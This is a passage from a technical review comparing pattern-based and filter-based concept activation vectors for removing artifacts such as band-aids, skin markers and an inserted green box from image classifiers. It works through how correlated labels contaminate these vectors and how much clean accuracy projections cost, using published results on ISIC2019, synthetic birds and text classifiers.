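In one of their simulations, the head's weights are (1, −1) and the artifact points along (1, 1), so the artifact doesn't affect the head's output. A pattern correctly gives an overlap of wᵀv = 0 for every angle of the noise, while a filter gives a positive or negative value depending on the angle. An analyst who used the filter to measure overlap before a projection would wrongly conclude that the artifact affects the output, and projecting the filter out would change the scores of clean images for no benefit.

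Patterns are also robust to bad labels. If a random share of the images marked as containing the artifact don't contain it, the mean of that group moves toward the other group's mean. The difference between the means gets shorter but keeps its direction. When Pahde and colleagues mislabeled a growing share of the images this way for a VGG16 network trained on ISIC2019, the filters deteriorated quickly but the pattern hardly changed.

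### Alignment with the measured change

In a real network, nobody knows the artifact's true direction in advance, so Pahde and colleagues approximate it with pairs of images that are identical except for the artifact. For each pair, they subtract the clean image's activation from the other image's activation to get the change the artifact caused. A CAV's alignment is its average cosine similarity with these changes.

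They also measured separability, which is how well the component along the CAV distinguishes images with the concept from those without it. At every convolutional layer of VGG16 networks trained on three data sets, patterns had better alignment and filters had better separability, which are the properties each estimator optimizes.

Bareeva and colleagues repeated the alignment test for four artifacts. One is the "green box", an object they placed beside synthetic birds, and the other three come from ISIC2019. They estimated each CAV once from pairs they generated by adding the artifact to clean images, and once from subsets of the original data, where the images with and without the artifact are different photographs.

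| Network and artifact | Pattern, generated pairs | Filter, generated pairs | Pattern, data subset | Filter, data subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, green box | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| ResNet-18, band-aid | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| ResNet-18, skin marker | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.089 |
| VGG16, green box | 0.779 | 0.132 | 0.345 | 0.119 |
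| VGG16, reflection | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| VGG16, band-aid | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| VGG16, skin marker | 0.608 | 0.128 | 0.443 | 0.121 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 0.859 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin marker | 0.440 | 0.088 | −0.012 | 0.056 |

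In 21 of the 24 comparisons, the pattern aligns better than the filter with the change that the artifact actually causes. The three exceptions all occur for EfficientNet-B0 with CAVs from subsets of ISIC2019. There, neither estimator captures much of that change for the band-aid or the skin marker, and the patterns for both artifacts are roughly orthogonal to it.

The columns for generated pairs are a less demanding test of the pattern than they seem, because when the two groups are the same images with and without the artifact, the difference of their means is exactly the average of the paired changes. That average will have a high average cosine with the changes, and hardly any other vector could do much better. So the low values are more informative than the high ones. An alignment of 0.406 for the band-aid in ResNet-18 suggests that band-aids move different images in quite different directions,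 in which case no single vector can remove all the changes.

The data-subset columns are closer to what a practitioner would face. A pattern includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so it may include class signal if the artifact occurs mostly in one class. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) finds the same weakness in language models, where a difference of means often mixes several concepts.

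Pairs don't fully remove this problem. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the green box can hide a bird's beak, in which case the change in activation also reflects the missing beak. They expect large sets of pairs to reduce the effect, but averaging only cancels side effects that vary from image to image. If the box hides the beak in most pictures, the average change still includes the effect of the missing beak.

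Alignment also limits how much of an artifact a projection can remove. If the artifact changes an image's activation by s, and v has cosine c with s, the projection removes a fraction c² of the squared length of s. If we take the average cosines for the green box in ResNet-18 at face value, projecting out the pattern from generated pairs would remove about 68% of the squared length, and projecting out the filter would remove about 1%.

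### The trade-off when correcting a network

The formula for the share of the class gap lost also works for the artifact, if we replace d with s. The share of the artifact's influence on the margin that a projection removes is

cos(w, v) × cos(v, s) / cos(w, s)

A filter can therefore look safer than a pattern. Suppose the noise correlation is still 0.9, but the classes differ along (1, 0) and the artifact points along (0.67, 0.74), which overlaps with the class direction. The head uses only the first coordinate.

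The pattern is (0.67, 0.74). Projecting it out removes all of the artifact's influence on the margin and 45% of the average class gap. The filter is (0, 1), and this head doesn't respond to that direction. Projecting it out therefore doesn't reduce clean accuracy or change any predictions on attacked images. RR-ClArC's penalty on the filter direction would also have no effect at the start of fine-tuning, because it is already zero.

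Pahde and colleagues compared the estimators in RR-ClArC corrections for the timestamp they had inserted into ISIC2019. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attacked accuracy. The ResNet-18 figures come from a 2024 preprint and the others from the version published in 2025. Logistic regression had the highest attacked accuracy of the four filter types in every row, tying with ridge regression on EfficientNet-B0.

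| Network | Uncorrected | SVM filter | Logistic filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| VGG16 | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.73 |

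On ResNet-18, the SVM filter raised accuracy on attacked images by 5 points and lowered it on clean images by 2, while the pattern raised it by 19 and lowered it by 8. Both gained about the same amount per point of clean accuracy lost, so on this network the SVM filter seems to apply a weaker version of the same correction. The search selected the same penalty weight for both, the largest it tried, so the weight doesn't explain the difference.

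Whether the pattern's tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common the artifact is. If timestamps appear equally often in all classes, the ResNet-18 corrected with the pattern is more accurate overall than the one corrected with the SVM filter once more than 30% of images have a timestamp. It overtakes the uncorrected network at almost the same percentage. Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, but a clinic may care much more about one kind of error than another.

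The large clean loss on ResNet-18 seems unusual. On the other four networks, the pattern lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points. The pattern's benefit is clearest on VGG16, where accuracy on attacked images rose by 41 points. In the heatmaps, the share of relevance on the timestamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but only to 0.55 with the SVM filter. For ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, the pattern's lead over the best filter on attacked images is only one or two points and isn't statistically significant.

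We should be careful about comparing ResNet-18 with the other rows, because Pahde and colleagues changed the training settings between the preprint and the published version. For EfficientNet-B0, which appears in both, attacked accuracy with the pattern rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

A filter can also do more damage than a pattern. In a second data set, the task was to estimate a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the artifact was raised brightness in 20% of the images of one age group. Correcting VGG16 with the SVM filter lowered clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69 and raised attacked accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70. The pattern raised attacked accuracy to 0.75 without lowering clean accuracy. The filter would do more damage if it had picked up class signal that the artifact lacks, as in the first two-number example, but Pahde and colleagues don't report the vectors' cosines with the class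 directions, so we can't confirm this.

ResNet-18 gave the opposite result on the same X-rays. Accuracy on attacked images was 0.73 with the SVM filter and 0.67 with the pattern, while accuracy on clean images was 0.74 and 0.75, respectively. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact direction in that network.

A recent comparison also favors patterns. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image network, to tell land birds from water birds when every training image showed the bird on the matching background. They penalized the network's dependence on the background, using a family of penalties that includes the one in RR-ClArC. The penalties worked better with a difference of means than with the classifier weights they tested. They estimated this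 difference under conditions close to ideal for a pattern, using 64 birds that each appeared on both backgrounds, so bird type could not leak into the vector through the labels.

All of these results come from fine-tuning, which can compensate for lost evidence, so we can't infer from them how much clean accuracy a plain projection would lose with each estimator. The results also show why clean accuracy alone is a poor way to choose an estimator, because a vector that misses the artifact altogether can leave clean accuracy unchanged.

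### When a filter is preferable

A filter is the better choice for detecting whether an image contains the artifact. In Bareeva and colleagues' experiments, a linear SVM detected the green box in EfficientNet-B0's activations with 90.1% accuracy on held-out images. However, SVM weights fitted to the same kind of data had an alignment of 0.002 with the change that the box causes, so a vector that detects an artifact very well can still be useless for removing it.

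Pahde and colleagues also recommend filters for concept bottleneck models, which score an image's activation on several named concepts and then classify the image from those scores. Because the classifier is trained on the scores, it can adapt to a slanted direction, so detecting the concepts accurately matters more than avoiding the slant.

A filter can also help predict the damage from projecting out a pattern. With noise covariance Σ, the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹s, so its dot product with d is proportional to sᵀΣ⁻¹d, whose square is the numerator of the whitened overlap between the artifact and the class signal. In the first two-number example, projecting out the pattern lowers accuracy even though the pattern's cosine with d is zero. The filter's cosine with d is −0.67, which correctly indicates the damage.

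A correction can use both estimators. Bareeva and colleagues use an SVM to decide which images need correcting and then project out a pattern.

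## How correlated labels put class signal into the artifact vector

The artifact vector can overlap with the class-mean difference d for two reasons. The network may encode the artifact and the class along shared directions, so that adding the artifact to an image moves its activation along d. Or the network may encode them along separate directions, but the estimated artifact vector mixes them because the artifact and the class occur together in the images we compare. Better estimation can remove only the second kind of overlap, because if the network shares directions, even a perfectly estimated artifact vector overlaps with d.

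Bareeva and colleagues' experiment with synthetic birds appears to be a case of shared encoding. They put a green box into a third of the class 0 training images and relabeled those images as class 1, so the network learned to treat the box as evidence for class 1. They then estimated the box's vector from class 0 birds alone, with and without the box, so that the labels couldn't introduce the difference between the classes into the vector. Clean class 1 birds still lay far along this vector.

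Estimated vectors often mix in signal from correlated labels because people usually compute each vector separately and ignore all other labels. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that, in photographs of faces, the vectors for "beard" and "mustache" align because the two often occur together. "Mustache" and "makeup" rarely occur together, which pushes their vectors in opposite directions.

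### Class composition in a difference of means

Suppose there are two classes and the artifact adds the same shift s to every activation. Let μ be the mean of the clean class 0 images, so the clean mean of class 1 is μ + d. Let p₁ be the share of class 1 among the images with the artifact, and p₀ its share among the images without it. The two group means are then μ + p₁d + s and μ + p₀d. The pattern-based CAV is their difference:

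h = s + (p₁ − p₀)d

We want to remove the first term. The second depends only on which images we happened to compare.

Suppose the true artifact shift s and the class direction d are orthogonal and equally long, and class 1 makes up 90% of the images with the artifact and 10% of those without it. The artifact vector is then h = s + 0.8d, and its cosine with d is 0.8/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.62, entirely because of class composition. For a head parallel to d, projecting out h removes 39% of the average class gap, whereas projecting out s would remove none.

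The loss is greater for a head that relies on the artifact, which is the kind of head people want to correct. If the head responds equally to s and d, projecting out h removes 88% of the class gap and 110% of the artifact's influence, so the artifact now counts slightly against the class it used to favor.

The overlap also depends on how strongly the network encodes the artifact. The table gives the cosine between h and d when s and d are orthogonal.

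| p₁ − p₀ | d half as long as s | d as long as s | d three times as long as s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

The estimate is worst when the artifact barely affects the activations. If the artifact doesn't change them at all, s is zero and h is parallel to d, so projecting out h removes the entire class gap. Deng and colleagues warn of this case and encountered it with networks that detect blond hair in celebrity photographs. They added a training penalty that brings the average activations of men and women closer together within each hair class. In one network, the penalty reduced the mean squared distance between these averages from 0.090 to 0.001 per coordinate. As that distance shrinks, the squared cosine between the gender direction and the class direction can rise toward 1, because the gender direction then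 reflects little except class composition.

Class composition can also hide a real overlap between s and d. If the two vectors are equally long and have a cosine of −0.8, the 90% and 10% shares above exactly cancel the overlap, so h is orthogonal to d. Projecting out h then removes none of the artifact's effect on a head parallel to d.

With more than two classes, the second term becomes the sum of the clean class means, each weighted by the difference between that class's shares in the two groups. In ISIC2019, band-aids occur only beside moles. A pattern that compares photographs containing band-aids with all others therefore equals the band-aid's shift, plus the mean of clean mole photographs, minus the mean of all photographs without a band-aid.

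This may partly explain why Bareeva and colleagues found poor alignment for vectors from subsets of ISIC2019. They drew the comparison images for those vectors from the artifact-free photographs in the collection, but used only classes associated with the artifact for their generated pairs.

### The same network with different estimation images

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, changed the estimation images while keeping the network fixed. They trained a VGG-16 on ISIC2019 images that contained no microscope artifact. They then inserted the artifact into a growing share of the melanoma images in the estimation set, which raised the artifact's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

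The network couldn't have learned to use the microscope, but a linear classifier's importance score for the microscope rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total across 18 artifacts and classes. The scores from filter-based and pattern-based CAVs stayed high and varied without a steady trend.

The composition formula may explain why the pattern's score didn't follow the correlation. Rane and colleagues found that this network filters out the microscope's signal before its last few layers, so s is close to zero there and h is nearly parallel to d. Scaling h to length 1 discards the size of p₁ − p₀, so a weak correlation gives almost the same direction as a strong one. This is an inference, because they report importance scores, not cosines with d.

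Their own method fits all the artifacts and classes together and assigns shared variance to the strongest contributor. It attributed less than 1% of the variance to the microscope in the last two layers at every correlation tested.

### Why a probe uses class features it doesn't need

A filter can in principle ignore the class if the artifact is easy to detect. In the 90% and 10% example, suppose half of all images contain the artifact and the noise is uncorrelated. A least-squares filter then has a cosine of 0.59 with d if the noise's standard deviation equals the length of s, but only 0.08 if the noise is a tenth as large.

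Kumar and colleagues prove that some filters use class features even when this can't improve their accuracy. They call the classifier that detects the concept a probe, and they call the class label the main task. Their lemma has three main premises:

- Some entries of the activation carry only the concept, and the others carry only the task.
- The concept entries alone are enough to classify the concept correctly in every training example.
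- The task entries also separate the margin points. These are the training examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only concept entries, and some direction in the task entries must divide those with the concept from those without it.

They also assume that the activations are centered at zero and that the feature extractor stays fixed. The lemma is about the max-margin probe, the boundary with the widest gap between classes, which an SVM is trained to find. Under these assumptions, the probe always gives the task entries some weight.

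Rotating the probe that uses only concept entries by a small angle φ toward the task direction widens its margin. The rotation multiplies the concept entries' contribution to each margin point's distance from the boundary by cos φ, a loss proportional to φ² for small φ. It also adds sin φ times the point's distance along the task direction, a gain proportional to φ. When φ is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss at every margin point, and the other examples, which started farther from the boundary, stay outside the margin.

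We can add figures to Kumar and colleagues' profession example, where the first number of the activation encodes profession and the second encodes gender. Suppose the common combinations of profession and gender lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rare ones at (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The second number alone identifies gender perfectly, with a margin of 1. The probe (0.71, 0.71) also identifies gender perfectly, and its margin of 1.41 is the widest possible. The probe's cosine with the profession axis is 0.71.

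### What the first projection does

Null-space projection treats the probe's weights as the artifact vector and projects that vector out. In this example, it turns an activation (m, p) into ((m − p)/2, (p − m)/2). As we saw earlier, after a slanted projection like this, a head that reads only the first number depends on gender.

Two people with the same profession are at (1, 2) and (1, −3). After the projection, their first coordinates are −0.5 and 2, so the head assigns the first person to the wrong profession. Both common combinations move to (0, 0), where the head can't separate the professions.

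Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes concept and task features in this way whenever the probe gives weight to both. Later projections can't undo the mixing, because a projection isn't invertible. If the probe used only task features, the first projection would damage those and leave the concept intact, but Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely.

### Task accuracy as the correlation rises

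Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on text classifiers. They trained a classifier to ignore the concept by using only examples with one value of the concept label, such as sentences without negation words. They then froze the classifier's head and repeated the null-space projection with a new probe each time. Since the head didn't use the concept, a correct removal would leave its accuracy unchanged.

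They varied κ, the share of examples in which the two yes-or-no labels agree. A value of 0.5 means the labels are uncorrelated, and 1 means they always agree.

| Main task | Concept | Accuracy after repeated projection |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between two sentences | Negation words | About 50% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
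| Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Number words in synthetic text | Sentence length | 50% for every κ, sooner at higher κ |

Retraining the head after each projection reduced the drop in accuracy, but the drop still exceeded 20% at κ above 0.8 on the three data sets reported. On the synthetic text, the model lost all its task accuracy even at κ = 0.5, so correlation can't be the only cause there.

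A single projection did much less visible harm. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about six projections. By then, changing sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had ignored length at the start. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy would have left a classifier that relied on length more than the original did.

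### How realistic the premises are

The experiments on real text don't test the most surprising part of the lemma, because they don't meet its second premise. At κ = 0.5, a probe detected the concept in the clean classifiers' activations with only about 50% accuracy, so those activations contained almost no trace of it, and the probe had little except task features to use. For the filter, this corresponds to a pattern with s = 0. The synthetic text does meet the premise, because the concept's own features identify it perfectly there.

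In two dimensions, the third premise fails easily. If the rare combination at (−1, 3) moved to (−1, 1), it would become a margin point, and the probe that uses only the second number would again have the widest margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that the premise is necessary when the concept occupies a single entry.

In a layer with hundreds of task entries, however, some direction will almost always separate a few dozen margin points, if only by chance. The probe will then use features other than the concept, but these may be largely unrelated to d. The lemma guarantees some contamination but does not give its size or its overlap with the class direction.

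In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a ResNet-50, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends toward the max-margin direction on separable data, at least with ordinary gradient descent, so this part of the lemma's setting is realistic. But average accuracy on new images was only 81%, so the perfect separation comes more from the number of dimensions than from features that fully predict the object.

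They also trained a second probe for each object on 50 images that the first probe had wrongly flagged, none of which contained the object. These probes detected the object with 74% accuracy and had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 with the first probes. The method itself produces some of that similarity, because the first probe selected the images and both probes used the same negative examples. Since the second probes were trained without any images of the object, their 74% accuracy must come from features that tend to appear with it.

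### Within-class differences and balanced samples

The simplest remedy for a pattern is to compare images of one class. Within that class, the mean of the images with the artifact minus the mean of those without it is exactly s, because d cancels. In the opening example, the cosine with d falls from 0.62 to 0. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea for filters and get a clean probe by training it on examples that share one task label.

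If the artifact occurs in several classes, we can average the within-class differences. We can also predict the activations from both the artifact label and the class label, which gives a weighted average of the same differences. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes a related correction for mutually exclusive concepts, such as "car" and "tree" in the same image patch. It selects patches by concept label before computing the covariance that gives the pattern.

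This remedy is limited for band-aids because only moles appear both with and without them. A within-class vector therefore captures the shift a band-aid causes beside a mole. That shift may differ beside a melanoma, where the dangerous error occurs.

Balancing the samples works for a pattern because the second term is zero whenever p₁ equals p₀, even if the classes aren't equally common. For example, if 90% of the images with the artifact belong to class 1, we can keep them all and choose a comparison set that is also 90% class 1.

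Balancing may not help a max-margin probe, because its solution depends on where the nearest examples lie, not how many there are. In the profession example, equal numbers of all four combinations still give a probe direction of (0.71, 0.71). Fitting the probe only on examples from one profession, with its own offset, gives (0, 1), the gender axis.

Neither remedy removes features that accompany the artifact within a class. If most moles with band-aids came from one clinic, the within-class difference would also include that clinic's lighting. On a melanoma task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison images can substantially change what a CAV represents.

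### Paired images

When the artifact vector is computed from pairs of the same image with and without the artifact, everything the edit leaves unchanged cancels out, including class, lighting and clinic. Bareeva and colleagues made such pairs for ISIC2019 by cutting artifacts out of some photographs, using a heatmap as a soft mask, and blending them into 1,000 clean ones. Kumar and colleagues recommend similar pairs for text, with each sentence rewritten by a person or a set of rules. They suggest training the classifier to represent both versions alike, and caution that the result depends on how varied the rewritten examples are.

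An inserted object can also cover something that matters for the class, as when the green box hides the bird's beak. Suppose this happens in a share q of the pairs, and losing the beak moves an activation by r. The average change is then s + qr. If r points along d and is as long as s, and s is orthogonal to d, then q = 0.8 gives a cosine of 0.62 between the average change and d. This is the same overlap as in the composition example, even though both images in each pair show the same bird.

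This complicates the evidence for shared encoding in the synthetic birds. Bareeva and colleagues made their pairs from class 0 birds. Hiding a class 0 beak removes evidence for class 0, which could move the activation toward class 1. Part of the overlap with clean class 1 birds may therefore come from hidden beaks.

The problem could be worse in the ten-class set, where the first four classes differ only in their beaks. If the artifact covered the beak, the artifact vector would contain the evidence that separates those classes. Placing the artifact over background avoids this. Where that isn't possible, one could cover the same pixels of the clean image with a neutral patch, so the beak is missing from both images.

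## How well measured overlap predicts lost accuracy

If overlap predicts collateral damage, we can measure the angle between an artifact vector and the class directions and know roughly what a projection will cost before applying it. The prediction depends on four premises:

1. The artifact vector v captures the artifact, so adding the artifact to an image moves its activation along v.
2. Clean images of different classes differ in their component along v.
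3. The head responds to that difference.
4. Removing the difference moves images across a decision boundary.

By the score-change formula, a projection affects clean images only if they vary along v and the head responds to v. Whether an image's prediction changes also depends on how far the image was from the boundary. The damage doesn't depend on v matching the artifact, so a badly estimated v can harm clean images just as much and still leave the artifact in place.

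### How much of the artifact the vector captures

Bareeva and colleagues measured how well their vectors aligned with the artifacts and what happened when they projected the vectors out. In the two-class set of synthetic birds, the green box makes a network predict class 1. In all three networks, the box's vector aligned well with the change that the box caused, with average cosines of 0.78 to 0.86. After the projection, accuracy on class 0 birds with a box beside them fell from 27% to 0% in VGG16 and from 6% to 3% in EfficientNet-B0, although we would expect it to rise with alignment this high. It rose from 12% to 100% in ResNet-18, but only because that network now predicted class 0 for every bird.

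At a cosine of 0.86, about half the length of the box's shift remains, and a head that has learned to react to the box may still respond to what remains. In heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction, the box's share of relevance stayed above half its original value in all three networks.

The results for the "reflection" artifact in ISIC2019 fit the premise better. In VGG16, its vector had an alignment of 0.92, and the projection raised accuracy on attacked images from 20% to 57%. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the alignments were 0.62 and 0.66, and accuracy on attacked images fell by 5 and 6 points.

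An average can also hide a lot of variation between images. Dreyer and colleagues computed alignment both as the average of the cosines for single images and as one cosine with the average change. The first was generally lower, so a vector can match the average change while many images move in other directions. They also found that a CAV can produce sensible heatmaps and still align poorly.

In large pretrained networks, one direction may capture even less of the artifact. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares projecting out one direction with training a classifier on edited examples in which only the spurious concept changes. On the paper's scale of improvement, projection scored 53.4 and training on edited examples scored 84.7 on one data set. On a task with celebrity photographs, the scores were 22.6 and 70.6. The paper attributes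 the gap to such networks spreading a concept over several redundant directions. If so, the overlap of a single v with the class directions describes only part of the artifact.

### Clean images along the vector

Bareeva and colleagues plotted histograms for 500 random clean images alongside all the images with the artifact to check whether clean images vary along v. In ResNet-18, clean class 1 birds lay far along the green box's vector, and clean photographs with white patches lay far along the reflection's vector. The bird histogram directly supports the premise, but the reflection histogram shows variation that may or may not separate the classes.

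For the ten-class bird data, Bareeva and colleagues inserted ten background objects into images of class 0 and estimated a vector for each object. They list the cosine of each vector with each of the ten class means in EfficientNet-B0. Of the 100 cosines, 36 exceed 0.5 in absolute value, and the largest is 0.90. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, because the layer has 1,280 channels.

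The list doesn't include cosines with d, but we can work out a minimum when two class means have cosines of opposite sign with v. Take artifact 8, whose cosine is 0.90 with the mean of class 2 (m₂) and −0.80 with the mean of class 4 (m₄). For d = m₂ − m₄,

vᵀd = 0.90‖m₂‖ + 0.80‖m₄‖, and ‖d‖ ≤ ‖m₂‖ + ‖m₄‖

The cosine between v and d is therefore at least 0.80, whatever the lengths of the two means. If the head's readout direction w is parallel to d, projecting out artifact 8 alone removes at least 64% of the average gap between these classes. The table gives the same calculation for all ten artifacts, using the two classes with the most extreme cosines.

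| Artifact | Lowest cosine with a class mean | Highest cosine with a class mean | Minimum cosine with d | Minimum gap lost, w parallel to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 (class 7) | 0.62 (class 3) | 0.62 | 38% |
| 1 | −0.78 (class 4) | 0.79 (class 2) | 0.78 | 61% |
| 2 | −0.73 (class 4) | 0.80 (class 2) | 0.73 | 53% |
| 3 | −0.78 (class 2) | 0.62 (class 5) | 0.62 | 38% |
| 4 | −0.46 (class 4) | 0.62 (class 8) | 0.46 | 21% |
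| 5 | −0.74 (class 7) | 0.54 (class 3) | 0.54 | 29% |
| 6 | −0.74 (class 6) | 0.77 (class 2) | 0.74 | 55% |
| 7 | −0.28 (class 3) | 0.33 (class 8) | 0.28 | 8% |
| 8 | −0.80 (class 4) | 0.90 (class 2) | 0.80 | 64% |
| 9 | −0.73 (class 7) | 0.49 (classes 3 and 9) | 0.49 | 24% |

In this network, the clean classes clearly differ along almost every artifact vector. Artifacts 7 and 8 would make a good test of the prediction, because their overlaps are very different and everything else about the network is the same. The test would be to project out each one alone and compare the accuracy lost.

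These percentages describe distances in activation space. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) derives a similar identity for whole subspaces, in which the overlap equals the average share of squared length lost in removal. The paper adds that effects on semantic content need separate evaluation.

### Whether the head uses the difference

Activations can vary along a direction that the head does not use. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) gives an example from models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its activation with the activations of the class names. Removing the directions that the paper identifies as noise left accuracy on everyday photographs unchanged. Removing the same number of random directions usually lowered it, although one model improved slightly. The loss therefore depends on which directions are removed, not only on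 how many.

Measures that take the head into account partly predict the effect of a removal. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from images and compared the drop in class probability with the change in an importance score, which estimates how much a concept contributes to a class. The rank correlation across concepts and classifiers was 0.66, which leaves much of the drop unexplained.

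The measured overlap depends on which artifact vector we compare with the class weights w. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) takes the cosine between the weights of a clinical classifier and those of a classifier for image metadata, and treats a high value as a sign of shortcut learning. Both vectors are filters, so correlated noise changes the direction of both. In the earlier example with a class direction of (1, 0), an artifact direction of (0, 1) and a noise correlation of 0.9, the best class weights have a cosine of −0.99 with the best artifact weights, but only −0.67 with the artifact's pattern.

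Bareeva and colleagues report cosines with class means but not with w. The heatmaps show that their networks responded to the artifacts, but not how strongly the heads used differences along v among clean images.

### Clean accuracy before and after the projection

Bareeva and colleagues projected out the artifact vectors after the last convolutional layer of three networks. They used patterns estimated from pairs of images with and without the artifact, so these results come from their best-aligned vectors. The two-class bird dataset has one artifact, the ten-class bird dataset has ten, and ISIC2019 has three: band-aid, skin marker and reflection. The table gives results on clean images as percentages. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, and its average over the classes falls sharply when a network stops predicting the rarer ones.

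| Images | Vectors removed | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class birds | 1 | ResNet-18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 98.7 | 28.6 |
| Two-class birds | 1 | VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.7 | 37.5 |
| Two-class birds | 1 | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 90.9 |
| Ten-class birds | 10 | ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 92.4 | 0.7 |
| Ten-class birds | 10 | VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.4 | 2.4 |
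| Ten-class birds | 10 | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.1 | 1.9 |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 79.4 | 21.5 |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 73.2 | 30.9 |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 82.0 | 8.5 |

Clean accuracy fell in all nine cases, usually by a lot. Correcting only the images that met a condition, such as a detector finding the artifact in them, restored most of the lost accuracy.

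The size of these losses is hard to interpret because several networks appear to give every image the same label after the projection. The percentages for the two-class birds fit a clean test set of 67 class 0 birds and 100 class 1 birds. On that set, a network that labels every bird class 0 would score 40.1%, and one that labels every bird class 1 would score 59.9%. These are exactly the accuracies of ResNet-18 and VGG16 after the projection, and the F1 scores match as well. Single-label output would also match the results for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on the ten-class birds, and for EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC2019, where the label must be the largest class, nevus. VGG16 on the ten-class birds comes close.

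Once a network gives every image the same label, more overlap can't lower its accuracy further. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a cosine of 0.9 does more harm than a cosine of 0.6.

The reference point may explain part of the collapse. In both bird sets, Bareeva and colleagues took the artifact-free images from class 0, and this choice tends to shift clean images of other classes toward class 0. ResNet-18's results fit this explanation, since it labeled every image class 0 in both sets.

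VGG16 on the two-class birds did the opposite and labeled everything class 1. A linear head couldn't do this if z were the mean of the clean class 0 birds in the test set, because the projection would leave their average margin unchanged. The reason may be that VGG16 has several nonlinear layers after its last convolution, or that the reference birds differ from the test birds. EfficientNet-B0 on the ten-class birds also moved away from class 0, and its accuracy on class 0 birds with artifacts fell from 97% to 0%.

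The ISIC2019 reference point is less clear. The artifact-free images came from the class associated with each artifact, which is nevi for the band-aid and benign keratoses (another harmless growth) for the reflection. With several artifacts, z is defined using images that belong to every artifact's comparison set. The band-aid and reflection sets may have no images in common, and the published description doesn't explain how z was chosen in that case.

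The three results well above the level of a constant prediction are more useful. On the two-class birds, EfficientNet-B0's errors on 167 clean images rose from about 1 to 14. Its vector was as well aligned with the green box as those of the other two networks, so alignment doesn't explain why it lost so much less accuracy. Its vector may have overlapped less with d, its head may have responded less to v, or its margins may have been wider. The paper gives no cosines for the green box that would let us decide between these explanations.

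On ISIC2019, the accuracy of ResNet-18 and VGG16 stayed 10 and 12 points above the 51.5% that a network would get by labeling every image a nevus. Their F1 scores fell much further than their accuracy, which suggests that performance dropped most on the rarer classes. For ResNet-18, Bareeva and colleagues also plot the cosines between the three artifact vectors and the eight class means, and the vectors are not orthogonal to the classes. The ResNet-18 result is the only one of the nine that has both published class cosines and a loss that can't be explained by the network predicting the same class for every image. But the projection removed all three vectors together, so we can't attribute the 22-point loss to any one of them.

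Dividing the loss evenly among the vectors would not solve this. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) removed more and more directions for one attribute from vision-language models. Removing five directions mostly changed accuracy on other attributes by less than 1%, but removing ten lowered it noticeably.

These experiments therefore support the claim that artifact vectors in trained networks often overlap strongly with the classes, and that projecting them out can destroy clean accuracy. The experiments don't establish how much accuracy a network loses at a given overlap.

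### An alignment index and a projection test

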